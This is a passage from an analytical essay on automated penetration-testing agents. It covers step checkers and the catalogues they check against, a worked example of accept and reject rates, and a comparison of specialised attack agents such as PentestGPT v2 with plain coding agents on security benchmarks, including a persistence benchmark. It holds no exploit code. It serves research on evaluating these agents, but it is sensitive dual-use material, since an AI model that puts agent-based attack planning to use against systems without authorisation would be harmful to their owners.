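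Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how serious the grounding problem is. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad aimed it only at symbolic AI and was hopeful about a solution, which he thought would combine symbols with neural networks. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) mentions a later argument by Steels that researchers had already solved it to some extent. The developer of a checker doesn't have to settle this dispute about meaning, but still faces a practical difficulty. Harnad objected to proposals to simply connect symbols to the world "in the right way" because most of the difficulty lies in picking out the right things. In a security checker, scanners and the software that reads their output have to pick them out, using evidence that the target may have falsified.

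### How fast catalogues age

The public register of software flaws gained about 40,000 entries in 2024, and the yearly number has grown since. Even at the 2024 rate of roughly 110 a day, a checker with a month-old copy of the register would lack over 3,000 entries. Attackers exploit only a small share of recorded flaws, so most of the missing entries would never matter, but nobody knows in advance which ones will.

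A catalogue of techniques goes out of date much more slowly than a catalogue of individual flaws. Most new flaws allow familiar kinds of attack, which is why MulVAL's general rules rarely had to change when new flaws appeared. A broad entry such as "exploit a flaw in a program that faces the internet" covers future flaws as well as known ones. Because the entry is so broad, a check against it would also pass an attempt to exploit a flaw that doesn't exist. A check against a catalogue of individual flaws would catch that error, but it would block sound steps as soon as the catalogue was out of date.

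### An invented case with 100 steps

Some invented numbers show how much the gaps can cost. Suppose an agent proposes 100 steps, of which 80 would work. The checker accepts 90% of the valid steps and 10% of the invalid ones:

| | Valid steps | Invalid steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 72 | 2 | 74 |
| Rejected | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Of the 74 steps that pass, 72 are valid, or about 97%. That looks excellent, but an attack needs several steps in a row. If the model's coverage of each step is independent of the others, the chance that all five steps of a valid path pass is

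*0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59*

The checker would therefore block about 41% of working five-step paths and about 65% of working ten-step paths. To let 90% of those five-step paths through, it would have to accept almost 98% of valid steps.

The 59% figure assumes that steps are covered independently, which is unlikely in practice. One undiscovered part of the network can contain every step of a path, while a well-documented part may have no gaps. The share of fully covered paths can range from 50%, if no path has more than one gap, to 90%, if gaps always fall together so that each path is covered completely or not at all.

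An agent may also have a second route. If two five-step paths share no steps and their coverage is independent, at least one survives about 83% of the time. This helps an agent that only has to reach D, but it helps less if the owner wants to know every way to get there.

In this example, the checker prevents 18 useless attempts but also blocks 8 good ones, so it is worth having only if blocking a good step does less than 2.25 times as much harm as making a useless attempt. A failed login usually wastes a few seconds, while blocking a good step can leave a serious weakness undiscovered, and in that case the checker does more harm than good. The balance changes if a useless attempt could lock an account or crash a service.

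### Reject, allow or ask

The 26 rejected steps are those that the model could not confirm. Rejecting them is only one possible response:

| Response | Valid steps lost | Invalid steps tried | Steps a person must review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Allow | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Refer to a person who is always right | 0 | 2 | 26 |

If the checker allows every unconfirmed step, the agent attempts the same steps as it would without a checker. The model can still be useful, because the software can mark those steps as unconfirmed and require stronger evidence afterwards. If the agent logs in to D from W and a separate log confirms it, the owner learns that the model lacked a connection. If the checker rejects the login, the owner doesn't get that evidence and the model stays wrong.

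Referral looks best in the table because the comparison is based on a reviewer who never makes a mistake. At five minutes each, 26 reviews would take more than two hours, and an agent working overnight would spend much of the night waiting. The reviewer may not know about the maintenance connection either, and would then have to investigate or guess.

The sensible response also depends on why a step was rejected. The model can contain evidence against the step, such as a firewall rule that blocks W from D, or it can contain nothing about the step. The closed-world assumption treats these cases alike. An owner could reasonably reject the step in the first case. In the second, the owner could allow it if the attempt is harmless and ask a person to decide if it is risky. For permissions, a missing entry still means that the system is off limits.

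### Do stronger models still need outside structure?

Nakano and colleagues predict that freer agents will do better in the long run. Whether they are right depends on how much these gaps limit a stronger model. A weak model benefits from a short list of sensible choices and loses little from the omitted techniques, since it would probably never have thought of them. A model that can find a new kind of flaw loses more. Nakano and colleagues used only older models in their trial, so they could not test this.

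Deng and colleagues found some evidence that an agent's design matters less with a better model. They ran five existing agent systems on 104 web-security tasks. The systems completed 27% to 39% of the tasks with GPT-4o and 40% to 49% with GPT-5. The researchers argue that the designs compensated for weaknesses that newer models no longer have: summaries made up for limited memory, separate roles helped models that followed long instructions poorly, and retrieved documents supplied missing knowledge of security tools.

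The systems' scores converge less than Deng and colleagues suggest. They report that the gap shrank by over half, but they measure it relative to the lowest score. In percentage points it fell only from 12 to 9, and the rest of the reported drop comes from the lowest score rising. The gap also did not keep shrinking. With GPT-5.2 and extended reasoning, four of the five systems scored between 50% and 61%, a gap of 11 points.

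In a second test, on 13 practice machines, the gap between the best and worst systems grew instead, from two machines with GPT-4o to four with GPT-5 across all five systems. The paper reports that the number of machines taken over rose from between four and six to seven or eight, but this leaves out Cochise, a system specialised for Windows company networks, which stayed at four. Cochise also kept its lead on that kind of network, where it took over two of five machines with GPT-5 and each of the others took over one.

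### Plain coding agents as a baseline

Comparing specialised systems with each other cannot show how well the same model would do without specialised structure. In tests by Peng and colleagues, the two commercial coding agents, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, had only general tools and a short prompt, but they scored 72 and 69, higher than most of the 13 specialised systems. The researchers conclude that a badly designed structure can limit a model's performance.

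Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, made this comparison their main subject. They first ran three general coding agents with GPT-5 on the same 104 web tasks that Deng and colleagues used, with a fresh random token planted in each. OpenAI's Codex did best and solved 70 tasks in each of two passes. Adding detailed security instructions lowered its scores to 64 and 58. The researchers then compared unmodified Codex with published results for two specialised systems that used nearly the same models:

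| Model | Plain Codex, average of two passes | Specialised system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.3% | MAPTA, 76.9% | 9.6 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | PentestGPT v2, 85% | 5.2 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | No result with this model | – |

The specialised systems did better on a single attempt, so the structure may have helped. But PentestGPT v2's 85% is the best of three trials, and its average of 83% is about three points above Codex's average. The two averages also come from different studies, and Dhakal and colleagues had to repair about 40 of the tasks before running them, so a difference that small could easily come from the set-up.

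Changing the model made a larger difference than either specialised system. Codex gained 25 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 with no new structure. The spending limit also rose, from $0.75 to $5 per task, but GPT-5.5 solved 89 of the 104 tasks for no more than $0.75 each. Its overall score of 92.3% leaves little room for any structure to show a benefit on these tasks.

Chance also has a large effect on which tasks an agent solves in a single run. Codex with GPT-5 solved 70 tasks in each of two runs, but only 59 tasks were solved in both. Over two runs, the plain agent solved 77.9% of tasks at least once with GPT-5 and 88.5% with GPT-5.2, slightly above the published scores of both specialised systems. An owner may sometimes gain as much from a second run as from a more elaborate agent, though the second run costs extra.

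### The case for PentestGPT v2

Deng and colleagues built PentestGPT v2 on the view that some planning failures remain however capable the model is. Software outside the language model keeps a tree of possible attacks and gives each route a difficulty score:

*difficulty = 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S)*

*H* is the estimated number of steps left, scaled against the other routes. *E* is the strength of the evidence, *C* is the share of the model's working memory already in use, and *S* is the success rate on that route so far. The agent gathers more information if the score is above 0.6 and attacks if it is below 0.3. Between those values, the language model decides. If the score stays above 0.8 after three attempts, the software drops the route.

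With Claude Opus 4.5, PentestGPT v2 completed 91% of the web tasks in its best trial and 89% on average, while the best older system completed about 60%. On a company network of five machines, PentestGPT v2 compromised the same four in all three trials. No older system compromised more than two, whether it ran on GPT-5.2, Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers argue from these results that larger models alone do not remove planning failures.

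Their ablation with GPT-5.2 added the parts one at a time:

| Version | Web tasks completed | Machines taken over in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 54% | 2 of 5 |
| With better tools | 68% | 2 of 5 |
| With difficulty scores and tree search | 77% | 3 of 5 |
| With a store of facts | 85% | 4 of 5 |

The basic agent is a poor baseline for the web tasks. Plain Codex completed 79.8% of them in the other study with nearly the same model, so a good general coding agent seems to provide most of the 31 points that Deng and colleagues gained from their additions. The network results are harder to attribute to a better coding agent, since better tools did nothing there, while tree search and the store of facts each added a machine. But neither study ran a plain coding agent on the network, and giving the older systems a stronger model does not show what that model could do in one, because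 those systems have limitations of their own.

PentestGPT v2 also differs from a fixed tree or a closed-world checker because its tree grows as the agent makes discoveries, and the software reconsiders a dropped route when new credentials might make it possible. Its success is good evidence for keeping memory and search outside the language model, but it provides little evidence about whether to block every step that a fixed model cannot confirm.

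The agent still has trouble with things nobody has documented. On PlayerTwo, the only one of 13 practice machines it never took over, it faced a custom protocol with no public documentation. It identified the service correctly and started testing it, but the software dropped the route after three failures. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the score cannot distinguish a difficult problem from a new one. In a live competition with newly released machines, the system, running on Opus 4.1, solved all eight easy and medium machines and two of the three hard ones, but neither of the two in the top difficulty category.

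### Trials with newer models

The newer trials do not settle the question. Lovelace and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 in the newer PentestGPT, in which program code controls the tasks and stores the evidence. This setup took over all three practice machines in every trial that counted. An older version with Kimi K2.5 solved one of the three and stalled on the others after about half the subtasks. The model, the software and the amount of human involvement all changed together, so the improvement could have come from any of them. All three machines also have public solutions, which the models may have seen in training.

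They then tried Claude Opus 5 on a longer target in three exploratory runs of up to 60 decisions each, and all three failed. The agent kept dividing the same two services into smaller and smaller investigations. Two of the final records contained no attempt at an attack, and the third contained four, none of which gained access. The agent never repeated a task it had already done, so lost information was not the obvious cause. This fits the view that planning failures persist even in better models, and it shows that keeping an orderly outside record does not fix them. The way the software divides up work may also have contributed.

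*CyberPersistBench* (2026) tests whether agents can install software on a system and keep their access to it. The models tested include GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek-V4-pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2. In a general-purpose agent loop, GLM-5.2 completed only 64 of 203 tasks with three attempts at each. The benchmark compares models and general coding agents, but does not test the effect of an attack graph or a catalogue.

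| Result | Models | Comparison with a plain agent on the same model? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tree, Nakano and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, Gemini-1.5, GPT-4 | No |
| Convergence, Deng and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 | No |
| Coding-agent baselines, Peng and colleagues | DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2 | Yes |
| Coding-agent baselines, Dhakal and colleagues | GPT-5, GPT-5.2 | Yes, but across studies |
| PentestGPT v2, Deng and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro | Only a basic agent, with GPT-5.2 |
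| Newer PentestGPT, Lovelace and colleagues | Opus 4.8, Opus 5 | No |

None of these trials used the strongest language models of late 2026, and the only comparisons with plain coding agents come from short web tasks. A more informative experiment would run one current language model on the same long network test twice, once in a plain coding agent and once with an outside model of the network, and count the valid steps that the outside model blocked.
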